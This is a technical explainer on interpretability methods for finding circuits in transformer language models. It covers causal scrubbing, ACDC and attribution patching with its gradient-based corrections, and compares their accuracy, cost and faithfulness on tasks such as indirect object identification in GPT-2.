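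Suppose a network receives three numbers, and the hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first exceeds 3, component B checks whether the second does, and component D outputs whether either check succeeded. The third number and a component C should not matter. On the input (5, 6, 7), the researcher can replace A's activation with its value on (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both. C's output can come from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes all such replacements in the same run, drawing a random input for each. If the average performance falls, some part of the hypothesis is wrong.

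In causal scrubbing, researchers swap activations that should mean the same thing and predict no change in the answer, whereas Geiger and colleagues' interchange interventions swap activations that should differ in meaning and are used to predict how the answer will change. Redwood Research argues for replacing activations with values from other inputs, rather than zeros or averages, because the claim under test is that a component carries no relevant information in the existing model, and zeroing or averaging its activations produces a slightly different model.

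The test can still pass a false hypothesis. It checks whether activations that should be interchangeable are interchangeable, which Redwood Research acknowledges is weaker than checking what they represent. It can also require a great deal of computation because treeifying multiplies the paths. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can skip the attention heads or pass through one of the 12, then skip the MLP or pass through it. This gives 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer, or 26¹² ≈ 10¹⁷ paths in 12 layers, even with each head's query, key and value treated as one input and token positions ignored. Path patching is the special case in which a path either matters or does not. It needs only two inputs per test, and most later work on circuits used this simpler approach.

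### ACDC: automating the search

Wang and colleagues searched for a circuit by hand, which took many rounds of patching and judgement. As a crude shortcut, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues patched each head separately on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which GPT-2 small usually completes with a number. They ranked the heads by effect and kept the strongest. Eight of the 144 heads recovered 98 percent of the effect, but the ranking does not show how the heads connect.

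Conmy and colleagues automated the backward search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). The researcher supplies prompts that elicit the behaviour, corrupted versions of them, a graph of the model and a threshold τ. ACDC then proceeds as follows:

1. Store the model's activations on the corrupted prompts, and start with the full graph.
2. Go to the output node and take one of the edges that lead into it.
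3. Feed the corrupted value through that edge alone, run the model, and measure how far the predicted probabilities have moved from those of the unmodified model.
4. If the distance grew by less than τ, remove the edge by leaving it corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.
5. Test the remaining edges into the node, then move back to the next node, and continue until the input.

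The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens and is zero only if they are identical. With G as the full model and H as the graph that remains so far, the rule for removing an edge is

KL(G, H without the edge) − KL(G, H) < τ

Each test requires one forward pass over the prompts. A node that has lost all its outgoing edges cannot affect the output, so the search can skip its incoming edges. A high threshold therefore makes the search faster and the circuit smaller. One IOI run, on 50 sentences from a single template and without treating queries, keys and values separately, took 8 minutes on an Nvidia A100 GPU. Runs that kept more than 10 percent of the edges sometimes took several hours. Miller and colleagues later released a faster implementation whose running time does not depend on how many edges are kept.

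Conmy and colleagues compared the results with circuits that other researchers had found by hand. One was for the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a year later than 17. Another was for the Docstring task, in which a four-layer model without MLPs names the next argument in the documentation of a Python function. Conmy and colleagues varied the threshold and scored the overlap by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 if some threshold perfectly separates the circuit's edges from the others and about 0.5 for a random ranking.

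| Task | Edges in the whole graph | Edges in the hand-built circuit | Edges in one ACDC circuit | Overlap score across thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | about 32,000 | 262 | 68 | 0.853 |
| IOI | 32,923 | 1,041 | 443 | 0.869 |
| Docstring | 1,377 | 37 | 34 | 0.982 |

All 68 edges that ACDC found for Greater-Than belonged to the hand-built circuit. They covered all five of its component types but only about a quarter of its edges. In the 8-minute IOI run, ACDC recovered nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. These nine, which included name movers and S-inhibition heads, were enough to perform the task.

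ACDC also helped other researchers make a new finding about how GPT-2 small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". In the circuit ACDC found, the MLP in layer 7 at the word "is" had more incoming connections than any other node, so information about gender seemed to collect at a word that has no gender. The researchers checked this route by examining attention patterns in unmodified runs and doing more path patching.

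### What ACDC misses

At the threshold used for the 8-minute run, ACDC found neither of the negative name movers. Lowering the threshold enough to include them produced the 443-edge circuit in the table, which also contained heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference instead of KL divergence, no threshold recovered the negative heads. These heads lower the logit difference, so a search that favors a high logit difference removes them.

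The same change of metric reduced the IOI overlap score from 0.869 to 0.589 and the Greater-Than score from 0.853 to 0.461, which is below chance. Part of the problem is that a circuit can have a larger logit difference than the whole model. On IOI, small subgraphs reached logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the whole model. KL divergence penalises any departure from the model's output, whether the circuit does the task better or worse.

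ACDC misses some redundant components whatever the threshold. When either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, ACDC permanently removes the first one it tests, because corrupting it changes nothing, and then keeps the second. Which head it keeps therefore depends on the order of the search. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this on a toy model. ACDC may also remove backup heads, since corrupting one changes little while the name movers still work.

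A circuit with a high overlap score can still fail at the task. On Docstring, the full model had an average logit difference of 0.48, but the 37-edge hand-built circuit had −1.6 and ACDC's closely matching 34-edge circuit had −1.7, so both gave wrong answers higher logits on average. An ACDC circuit of 98 edges, found with the logit difference as the metric, reached 0.32. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-built circuits are unreliable as ground truth, because the researchers who built them probably included unneeded edges and missed important ones.

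ACDC automates only the patching. Researchers must choose the behaviour, the prompts, the metric and the units of the graph themselves, then work out what the remaining components do. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still presents ACDC as its example of automated circuit discovery. Because ACDC needs one run per edge, Syed, Rager and Conmy soon compared it with a gradient method that estimates all the effects from a few runs.

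### How much the score depends on the test

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovers 87 percent of the logit difference. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit on the same task and obtained scores from below 0 to above 100 percent, depending on the details of the test.

The original test replaced whole heads with averages, except at the token positions where the circuit uses them. The circuit also specifies edges, so Miller and colleagues removed the unlisted edges instead of the unlisted heads. The scores rose, and the median went well above 100 percent when token positions were kept separate. They find this concerning because that version of the test best matches the original hypothesis. Replacing activations with values from individual sentences rather than averages tended to lower the scores, and so did ignoring token positions. Scores also rose with the number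 of sentences in the average, and they were higher for one order of the two names than the other.

A circuit's score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Dividing the averages gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85 percent, whereas averaging the two percentages, 75 and 500, gives 288 percent. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which also gives the lower score on IOI. Some individual sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can hide sentences where the circuit's logit difference is much too large or too small.

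Miller and colleagues found the same problem outside IOI, in a circuit for recalling which sport a famous athlete plays. When they replaced activations throughout the model with averages, accuracy fell to about 33 percent, the level of a random guess among three sports. When they instead patched in activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0 percent, even with the circuit left in place. The patched activations removed information and also introduced a wrong answer.

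Miller and colleagues investigated the difficulty using a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew exactly, because a compiler had written its weights. The model computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input of the same length. Replacing that edge's value with its value on another input of the same length changes nothing, so by this test the edge is not part of the circuit, whereas replacing it with zeros destroys the position information, so by that test it is. Conmy and colleagues had used zeros to define the correct circuit but values from other inputs to search for it, and ACDC had scored poorly. When Miller and colleagues used values from other inputs for both, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

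They conclude that a set of prompts does not by itself determine a correct circuit. If the circuit for IOI should include the mechanism that leads the model to output a name at all, they recommend using zeros as the replacement values. If it should cover only the choice between names, they recommend averages. On this view, 87 percent is a legitimate score for one version of the question, but comparing it with a score from a different kind of replacement is not very informative.

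The variation persists in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), whose circuits consist of learned sparse features rather than heads. On a scale where 1 means the circuit matches the full model, one circuit for a small model scored 3.48 and one for a larger model scored 0.07. Lowering the threshold for including a feature brought the scores slowly and unevenly towards 1.

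Another response is to replace the single score with statistical tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tests whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit has superfluous parts. Of six circuits from earlier research, the Docstring circuit passed the test for superfluous parts. Removing a fifth of the edges from two of the others had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

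## Attribution patching, which estimates every patch from one set of gradients

Activation patching needs a new forward pass for every activation patched. To avoid this, Nanda proposed attribution patching in a project he worked on at Anthropic in early 2022 and wrote up later. The method estimates the effect of each patch without running it, by multiplying the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the activation by the change the patch would make to that activation.

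### Deriving the estimate

Take one activation, such as the output of a head at the last token. Let f(a) be the logit difference when the model runs on the corrupted prompt with this activation set to a and everything after it recomputed. An activation patch measures f(a_clean) − f(a_corrupted). A first-order Taylor expansion approximates f by the straight line (or, in many dimensions, the flat plane) that touches it at the corrupted value:

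f(a_clean) ≈ f(a_corrupted) + (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∇f(a_corrupted)

Subtracting f(a_corrupted) from both sides gives the estimate:

estimated effect = Σ (clean activation − corrupted activation) × (gradient of the metric in the corrupted run)

The sum runs over the elements of the activation, 768 of them for a head's output at one position in GPT-2 small.

Suppose an activation has only two elements. Its clean value is (2, 1), its corrupted value is (0, 1), and the gradient in the corrupted run is (0.5, −3). The estimate is

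(2 − 0) × 0.5 + (1 − 1) × (−3) = 1.0

so the patch should raise the logit difference by about 1. The metric is six times as sensitive to the second element as to the first, but that element has the same value in both runs and contributes nothing. An element that differs greatly between the runs also contributes nothing if its gradient is zero.

The estimate would be exact if the logit difference were a linear function of the activation. In a transformer, attention softmaxes, neurons and layer normalisation make the function nonlinear, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how much the function curves between the original and patched activations.

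To estimate the effect of patching corrupted values into the clean run, the researcher uses the same formula but takes the gradient in the clean run and reverses the subtraction.

### What it costs

The gradients come from backpropagation, the algorithm that developers use to train neural networks. It starts at the output and works back through the layers, and on the way it computes the derivative of the output with respect to every intermediate value. Training uses the derivatives with respect to the weights. Attribution patching uses the ones with respect to the activations:

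1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, store every activation and compute the logit difference.
3. Run backpropagation from that logit difference and store the gradient at every activation.
4. For each activation of interest, subtract, multiply and sum.

Two forward passes and one backward pass are therefore enough to estimate the effect of patching every activation in the model. The fourth step is arithmetic on stored numbers and takes very little time by comparison.

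Nanda counts a backward pass as roughly two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. Patching every head of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes, so attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster. By the same arithmetic, it would be more than 7 million times faster for individual neurons at individual positions, because the number of passes needed for patching grows with the number of neurons, while the compute needed for the estimate hardly changes.

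Nanda acknowledges that coarse-to-fine patching reduces attribution patching's advantage. If a researcher patches every head once, then patches only the 20 with the largest effects one position at a time, the sweep takes 1,200 + 2,000 = 3,200 passes, and the advantage falls from a factor of 30,000 to 800.

Linearity also makes the estimates within a layer add up. A head's estimate over the whole prompt is the sum of its estimates at each position, an attention layer's is the sum over its heads, and an MLP's is the sum over its neurons. A researcher can compute estimates for the finest division once and add them up for any coarser one. But the estimates for a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8 do not add up to their joint effect, because part of the first head's effect may pass through the second.

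### How well it worked on IOI

Nanda tested the estimate against real patches on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using several kinds of activation:

| Activation | Agreement with activation patching |
|---|---|
| Head outputs, over the whole prompt or at single positions | Good |
| Queries, keys, values and attention patterns of heads | Good |
| Outputs of attention layers, and of MLPs after the first | Good |
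| Output of the first MLP | Poor |
| Whole residual stream at one layer and position | Poor |

Head outputs are small relative to the residual stream they are added to, so replacing one moves the model only slightly from the point where the researcher took the gradient. Replacing the whole stream at a position moves the model much further, but Nanda found that even then the map of estimates roughly showed where the information was.

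The first MLP fails for a different reason, as far as he can tell. In GPT-2 small it seems to act largely as an extension of the token embedding, and later layers use its output instead of the embedding itself. There are only about 50,000 tokens, with nothing meaningful halfway between "John" and "Mary", so the gradient at one name is a poor guide to what happens at the other.

Attribution patching may reveal redundant heads that activation patching misses. When a name mover stops working, the backup heads adjust their attention, and the change can cancel out over the full step from the corrupted to the clean value, so an activation patch shows little effect. The gradient picks up the response partway through the step, so the estimate flags the head, though the estimate's size and even its sign may be wrong.

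This evidence comes from one task on one small model, and Nanda described the project as incomplete. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) compared the method with activation patching on the Greater-Than task in GPT-2. The five heads each method ranked highest overlapped by 70.1 percent, or about three and a half heads out of five. On IOI, attribution patching underestimated the effect of head 4.11, a previous token head in Wang and colleagues' circuit, by a factor of 4.4.

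### Generating hypotheses rather than confirming them

Nanda presents attribution patching as an exploratory tool. The researcher uses the estimates to pick, say, the 100 most promising activations, then runs activation patching on each, which takes 100 forward passes. They can follow up with more demanding methods such as causal scrubbing.

When attribution patching is used this way, underrating an important head is a worse error than overrating an unimportant one. Running the real patch on an overrated head corrects the mistake and takes only one forward pass, but the researcher never tests a head that the method underrated, as it did head 4.11.

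Nanda defends attribution patching mainly by arguing that it mostly fails where activation patching also fails. In an AND circuit, for example, patching clean A into the corrupted run recovers nothing, because B is still 0. If the circuit is written as the product A × B, its gradient with respect to A is B, so the estimate for A is also 0.

With either method, the researcher can fix this by choosing prompts that differ in only one of the inputs, or by patching B first and then looking at A. With B set to 1, the slope is 1 and the estimate is correct. Each change to the run requires new gradients, but this still takes little compute.

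The defence is less convincing when the output depends on a single activation in a strongly nonlinear way. A real patch still measures the effect correctly, but the estimate uses only the slope at the starting point. Nanda expected this problem in circuits with many MLP layers and near attention weights that start close to 0 or 1, though he called these expectations speculation with limited empirical backing.

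### Estimating edges

The saving matters even more for path patching, which needs far more runs. Nanda extended the estimate to edges by combining the sender's output with the gradient at the receiver's input:

estimated effect of an edge = (clean output of sender − corrupted output of sender) · (gradient of the metric at the receiver's input)

One backward pass is enough for all the edges because a receiver's input is the sum of the outputs of every earlier component. Adding a small vector to any term shifts the sum by that vector, so the metric has the same gradient with respect to every term. Syed and colleagues use this argument to show that they need only the gradient at the receiver's input, which backpropagation already computes.

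GPT-2 small has 157 possible senders (144 heads, 12 MLPs and the embedding) and 445 receiving inputs (the query, key and value of each head, the 12 MLP inputs and the final output). Estimating all 32,491 edges between them requires 157 difference vectors and 445 gradient vectors at each token position. The estimate for each edge is the dot product of the sender's difference vector and the receiver's gradient vector, summed over positions. A single matrix multiplication computes all the estimates, with the divisor in layer normalisation treated as a constant.

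Patching an edge also changes less than patching a node, since the patched signal reaches only one receiver. Nanda therefore expected the approximation to hold at least as well for edges.

His IOI results recovered several connections that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching:

- Induction head 5.5 acted mostly on the S-inhibition heads.
- S-inhibition head 8.6 took its value input from the induction heads and from duplicate token head 3.0, and affected the queries of name movers and similar heads.
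- Name mover 9.9 received its query from the S-inhibition heads. It also fed into the queries of the negative name movers, which Nanda had not expected and which may be part of how the backup behaviour works.

Nanda found the full map messy and had to filter it for heads he already knew were important before he could learn much from it.

He also tried a variant that needs no corrupted prompt. It multiplies each attention weight by its gradient in a single run, which estimates the effect of setting that weight to zero. This works on any text, but it loses the control that a prompt pair provides. On IOI it may also pick up heads that help the model recognise that a name should come next. One of his suggestions for further work was to stop gradients at the attention patterns, so that every head becomes linear.

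### Edge attribution patching against ACDC

Syed and colleagues turned the edge estimate into a search method, edge attribution patching (EAP). They estimate the effect of corrupting each edge in the clean run, average the estimates over a set of prompt pairs, take absolute values and keep the k highest-scoring edges. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, credit the edge estimate itself to Nanda.

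EAP cannot use the KL divergence that Conmy and colleagues recommended for ACDC. The unmodified model's divergence from itself is zero, which is the minimum, so the gradient there is also zero and every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues instead used each task's own metric, such as the logit difference on IOI.

"Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery" compared EAP with ACDC on the IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring tasks, scoring both by overlap with circuits researchers had identified by hand. EAP had the larger area under the ROC curve on IOI and Greater-Than, while ACDC with KL divergence did better on Docstring. Averaged over the three tasks, EAP scored higher than every earlier method, even though ACDC performs the patches that EAP estimates.

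### Why a rough estimate could find a better circuit

The result is more surprising because the estimates are rough. On Docstring, which uses a model small enough to patch every edge, Syed and colleagues plotted the estimates against the real effects. The correlation was weak, with an R² of 0.27, and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, so a typical estimate was about twice the real effect. The outliers they examined were all edges that start at the embeddings.

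The apparent conflict arises partly from combining results on different tasks. Syed and colleagues measured the weak correlation between estimated and actual patching effects on Docstring, where EAP lost to the best version of ACDC. The same check on IOI and Greater-Than, where EAP won, would have taken too much compute, so the estimates may have been more accurate on those tasks.

The overlap score also depends only on the order of the edges, so doubling every estimate would not change it, and neither would large errors among edges that all rank near the top. On IOI, most edges outside the circuit scored close to zero, and only six scored below −0.25 or above 0.25.

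ACDC uses real patches, but its results also depend on the order in which it tests edges, and it drops the negative name movers when its metric is the logit difference. EAP scores every edge in the intact model and keeps edges with large effects of either sign. On IOI, corrupting edges from the name movers mostly lowered the logit difference, and corrupting edges from the negative name movers mostly raised it, so both groups had high absolute scores.

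Attribution patching did less well on edges from the earlier parts of the IOI circuit. Scores for previous token, duplicate token, induction and S-inhibition heads centred on zero, so a strict cut-off would probably keep the end of the circuit and lose much of its beginning.

### Later comparisons

Later researchers have not consistently reproduced EAP's advantage. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reran the comparison in *PAHQ*, using each task's own metric. EAP scored 0.70 on IOI against 0.97 for ACDC, and 0.83 on Docstring against 0.94. It was slightly ahead only on Greater-Than, by 0.89 to 0.87. However, Conmy and colleagues had reported 0.589 for ACDC on IOI with the logit difference, so some difference between the two evaluations must matter more than the choice of algorithm.

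*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) is closer to the original finding. It compares the methods on whole heads rather than edges, and reports that ACDC often took hours and recovered the hand-built circuits no better than the faster methods did.

The overlap score says little about whether a circuit works, and EAP looks weaker on tests that run the circuit. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, used 200 IOI examples from 30 templates and had each method remove 96.6 percent of the edges of GPT-2 small. They then measured how far each circuit's predictions diverged from the full model's:

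| Method | Running time | KL divergence from the full model (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 21 seconds | 3.47 |
| ACDC | 18,783 seconds (about 5.2 hours) | 0.92 |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 seconds (about 46 minutes) | 0.25 |

EAP was almost 900 times faster than ACDC, but its circuit was much less faithful. More data did not help EAP, whose divergence rose slightly to 3.78 with 100,000 examples. Even ACDC's circuit did worse than a random choice between the two names, which Bhaskar and colleagues put at a divergence of 0.69. Their own method, Edge Pruning, gives every edge an adjustable weight between 0 and 1 and trains all the weights together.

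A likely reason is that EAP scores each edge separately, so the top k edges do not always form the unbroken paths from input to output that a circuit needs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) chose ACDC for this reason. It also tested EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP that averages gradients over several points, on models with more than 160 million parameters. At the same circuit size, the EAP-IG circuits recovered 2 to 15 percent of the full model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits recovered 79 to 99 percent.

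How researchers select edges can matter as much as the scores. Hanna and colleagues got more faithful circuits from the same kind of scores by choosing edges with a greedy search instead of taking the highest-scoring ones. They also point out that circuits built from actual patching scores are imperfect, since those scores too treat each edge in isolation.

ACDC has become faster as well. Wang, Yang and colleagues cut an ACDC run on GPT-2 from 99 minutes to about 21 by computing only the head under test in 32-bit precision and the other heads in 8-bit. Each forward pass takes less compute, but the number of passes is the same, so compute is still a problem for models with tens of billions of parameters.

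Syed and colleagues recommended running EAP first, then ACDC on the remaining edges. On Docstring, this combination recovered the circuit better than EAP alone. If EAP kept a tenth of the edges in GPT-2 small, ACDC would need about 3,200 tests instead of 32,491. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, includes both among its stable methods so that users can check one method's circuit against the other's.

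## Where the gradient estimate goes wrong, and the corrections

Attribution patching replaces a curve with a straight line, so it fails where the curve bends between the corrupted and the clean value. Suppose the metric depends on one activation a as

L(a) = max(0, a − 1)

The metric stays at 0 until a reaches 1, then rises one for one. If the corrupted value is 0 and the clean value is 3, patching in the clean value raises the metric from 0 to 2, so the true effect is 2. The estimate multiplies the change in a, which is 3, by a gradient, and the answer depends on where the researcher takes that gradient:

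| Where the gradient comes from | Gradient | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The corrupted value, a = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The clean value, a = 3 | 1 | 3 |
| The average over the route from 0 to 3 | 2/3 | 2 |

The average gives the exact answer because the gradient is 0 over the first third of the route and 1 over the rest. The estimate of 0 is more harmful than the estimate of 3 because no researcher would check it with an exact patch.

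### Averaging the gradient along a route

Hanna and colleagues adapted integrated gradients, an older technique for scoring input tokens, to the edge estimate. Their method, EAP-IG, runs the model on blends of the two prompts. With z as the token embeddings of the clean prompt and z′ as those of the corrupted one, the blends are

blend k = z′ + (k/m)(z − z′), for k = 1, …, m

An edge's score is the change in the sender's output multiplied by the gradient at the receiver's input, averaged over the m blends. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, so they need gradients from five runs instead of one. In the worked example, five evenly spaced points give an average gradient of 0.8 and an estimate of 2.4, and ten points give an estimate of 2.1. The blends also make KL divergence usable as the metric, because its gradient is zero only on the unmodified run.

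On six tasks in GPT-2 small, including matching capitals to countries and verbs to subjects, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as plain EAP's. Circuits built from exact patching scores were sometimes more faithful than either. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a study of how to edit a model's knowledge, uses EAP-IG because plain gradients vanish at saturated neurons, which leaves important intermediate nodes out of the circuit.

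The estimate in the worked example is exact because only the patched activation is moved, in a straight line, and everything else follows from it. EAP-IG loses this exactness because blending the prompts moves every activation at once. The blends are also mixtures of "John" and "Mary" that no text produces. Following a separate path for each component avoids this but takes far more compute. *When Attribution Patching Lies* estimates that this takes about 25 GPU-days per task for the attention heads of an 8-billion-parameter model, with ten points per head.

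### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two situations in which the estimate misses important components, and built a corrected version of attribution patching, AtP*, with a fix for each.

The gradient estimate can be far too small when attention is saturated, because the softmax is nearly flat when one token receives almost all of a head's attention. Suppose that token's score exceeds the log-sum-exp of the other tokens' scores by 7, which gives it a weight of 0.999, and that patching its key lowers its score by 10. The weight falls to 0.047. But the slope of the weight with respect to the score is 0.0009 before the patch, so the estimate predicts a fall of 0.009, about a hundred times too small.

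The correction recomputes the softmax exactly with the patched query or key, then multiplies the change in the attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. This leaves a linear approximation only for the part of the model after the softmax. Computing the correction for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

The gradient estimate also goes wrong when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the metric by 1 directly but lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5 percent, the estimate is 1 − 0.9975 = 0.0025, which is 20 times too small. Kramár and colleagues therefore compute the gradient once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Some of these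 runs block the opposing indirect effect, so the component no longer appears unimportant. This takes one backward pass per layer, or about half that computation if the researcher reuses intermediate results.

Kramár and colleagues tested both repairs, recomputing the softmax and blocking layers, on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. On a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country, plain attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys in the 12-billion-parameter model low, and recomputing the softmax corrected most of them. Blocking layers corrected a few badly misranked neurons. For two of the three neurons they highlight, the direct effect was about 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected when direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so its low estimate must have another cause. Cancellation also varies from prompt to prompt,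 so blocking layers helps less when researchers average over many prompt pairs.

### Replacing the gradient with relevance rules

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but change the backward pass. They take their rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that starts with the model's output and divides it among the components of each earlier layer:

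- For layer normalisation, treat the divisor as a constant.
- For attention, treat the attention weights as constants.
- For a neuron's activation function, use the ratio of output to input instead of the slope.
- For a product of two signals, which some models use as a gate, halve the result so that the product does not count twice.

The ratio of an activation function's output to its input varies less than the function's slope. For GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, the slope at an input of −1 is about −0.08, while the ratio is 0.16. RelP needs no more passes than attribution patching.

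Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. RelP agreed better with the exact effects, most clearly for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where Nanda had found attribution patching unreliable. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

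All these prompts came from three similar templates, and a correlation does not show whether the estimates are the right size. The rules also do not fix the worked example, because a network would compute max(0, a − 1) with a ReLU neuron whose input is a − 1, and the ratio of that neuron's output to its input equals its slope. Holding the attention weights constant removes any effect a component has by changing where a later head attends, which is how the S-inhibition heads influence the name movers.

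### Adding the curvature

A more general repair is to add the next term of the Taylor expansion. With δ as the change in the activation and H as the matrix of second derivatives of the metric,

effect ≈ gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

For L(a) = a² and a patch from 1 to 3, the gradient estimate is 4. The second-order term adds another 4, which gives the true effect of 8. For a head output of 768 numbers, the Hessian H would have about 590,000 entries, but the correction needs only the product Hδ, which can be computed with a second backward pass through the first one.

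*When Attribution Patching Lies* argues that the error depends on the curvature of the whole network after the patched component. In three model families, this curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own nonlinearity, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting neurons with only their own curvature produced errors above 750 percent, worse than no correction. The paper therefore regards the repairs in AtP* as incomplete. Those repairs still recovered many missed queries and keys, so computing a nearby softmax exactly helps, but it leaves errors from later layers.

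The second-order correction overshoots if the activation moves too far, so the paper also splits the move into five steps and corrects each one. In the worked example, a single correction at a = 0 adds nothing because the function is straight there, while five steps give 1.8. The table reports the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

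| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well on IOI in Llama-3.1-8B but barely helps on facts. Each component needs its own backward passes, two for one correction and ten for five steps, so the method no longer scores the whole model at once. On the 8-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models, a single correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task. The errors on facts are puzzling because the estimate should converge on the true effect as the steps get smaller. In Gemma-2-2B, integrated gradients with ten points per head also left an error of 41 percent on facts. The metric may change abruptly over a short part of the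 route, or the estimate may differ from the patching result for a reason other than curvature.

Dividing the second-order term by the first-order estimate gives a warning score. Head 4.11, which attribution patching underrates on IOI, has a score of 1.32. The correction moves it from 27th place to 12th, and its true rank is 7th. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40 percent of all components, and most of those estimates were fine. Computing the score also gives the one-step correction, so the score is mainly useful for deciding which components need further steps or an exact patch.

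### Learning the error from a few exact patches

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use exact patches to find out how wrong the other estimates are. Their method, Guided-AP, exploits the fact that many errors on the same prompt have the same sign. For one layer of neurons it works as follows:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect by attribution patching.
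2. Divide the neurons into eight equal groups by the size of the estimate, and patch a few from each group exactly.
3. Take the median error in this sample and add it to every estimate that remains unmeasured.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on exact patches of the neurons with the largest estimates.

Correcting the estimates with the median error from a sample of neurons lowered the average error by 17 to 26 percent in Gemma-2-9B, compared with spending the same running time only on the largest estimates. This took 256 exact patches per layer of 14,336 neurons. In Qwen3-32B the reduction was 14 to 18 percent. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang, Zheng and Wang took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the result got worse in eight of nine settings.

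Whether Guided-AP saves time depends on the task. On IOI in Gemma-2-9B, patching only the neurons with the largest estimates needed 2,416 patches per layer to reduce the error to 1 percent of the total effect, and took 7.9 times as long as Guided-AP. On subject–verb agreement, 32 patches were enough, so Guided-AP was slower. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction mostly improves the estimates of the smaller effects.

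Zhang, Zheng and Wang also tried to learn each attention head's typical error on some prompts and use it to correct estimates on others. This cut the error by 75 to 79 percent for average effects on factual prompts, but raised it by 52 percent on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. They attribute the increase to having measured mostly heads with large estimates. Using past errors to choose which heads to patch saves computation overall only after 1,900 to 24,000 prompts.

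### Gradients without a corrupted prompt

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang et al.) uses no prompt pairs. The method computes the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights, averages it over paraphrases of each prompt, and applies a singular value decomposition separately to the heads and the MLP of each layer. The decomposition finds the few directions that the gradients for different prompts share. A head ranks high if its layer's gradients agree across prompts and the head accounts for a large share of those directions.

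In the reported results, this spectral analysis matches or exceeds EAP and its variants on 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and its ten highest-ranked heads on IOI all belong to the known circuit. However, the score has no sign and does not estimate the effect of any patch. Averaging over paraphrases would not fix saturation either, because a flat region of the model gives small gradients on every paraphrase. For heads, the analysis covers only the OV weights, and the recovery test still needs corrupted activations.

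### Which method leads on the benchmark

These studies measure different things. Some compare estimates with exact patches of single components, while others run whole circuits. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues built, does the latter. It scores circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's edges upwards, by

f = (LD_circuit − LD_empty) / (LD_model − LD_empty)

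where LD is the logit difference and the empty circuit has every component replaced by its value on the counterfactual prompt. One summary measure, CPR, is the area under the curve of f against circuit size. It rewards circuits that do the task well. The other, CMD, is the area between that curve and 1, so it penalises any departure from the full model. If f is 1.5 at every size, CPR is 1.5, which looks better than a perfect match, while CMD is 0.5, which looks worse.

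Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG was best on average on both measures. Exact patching of every edge did not always score best. On IOI, its CMD was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG's was 0.02. They had to run exact patching on fewer examples, which may explain part of the gap. Exact patching also still scores each edge in isolation.

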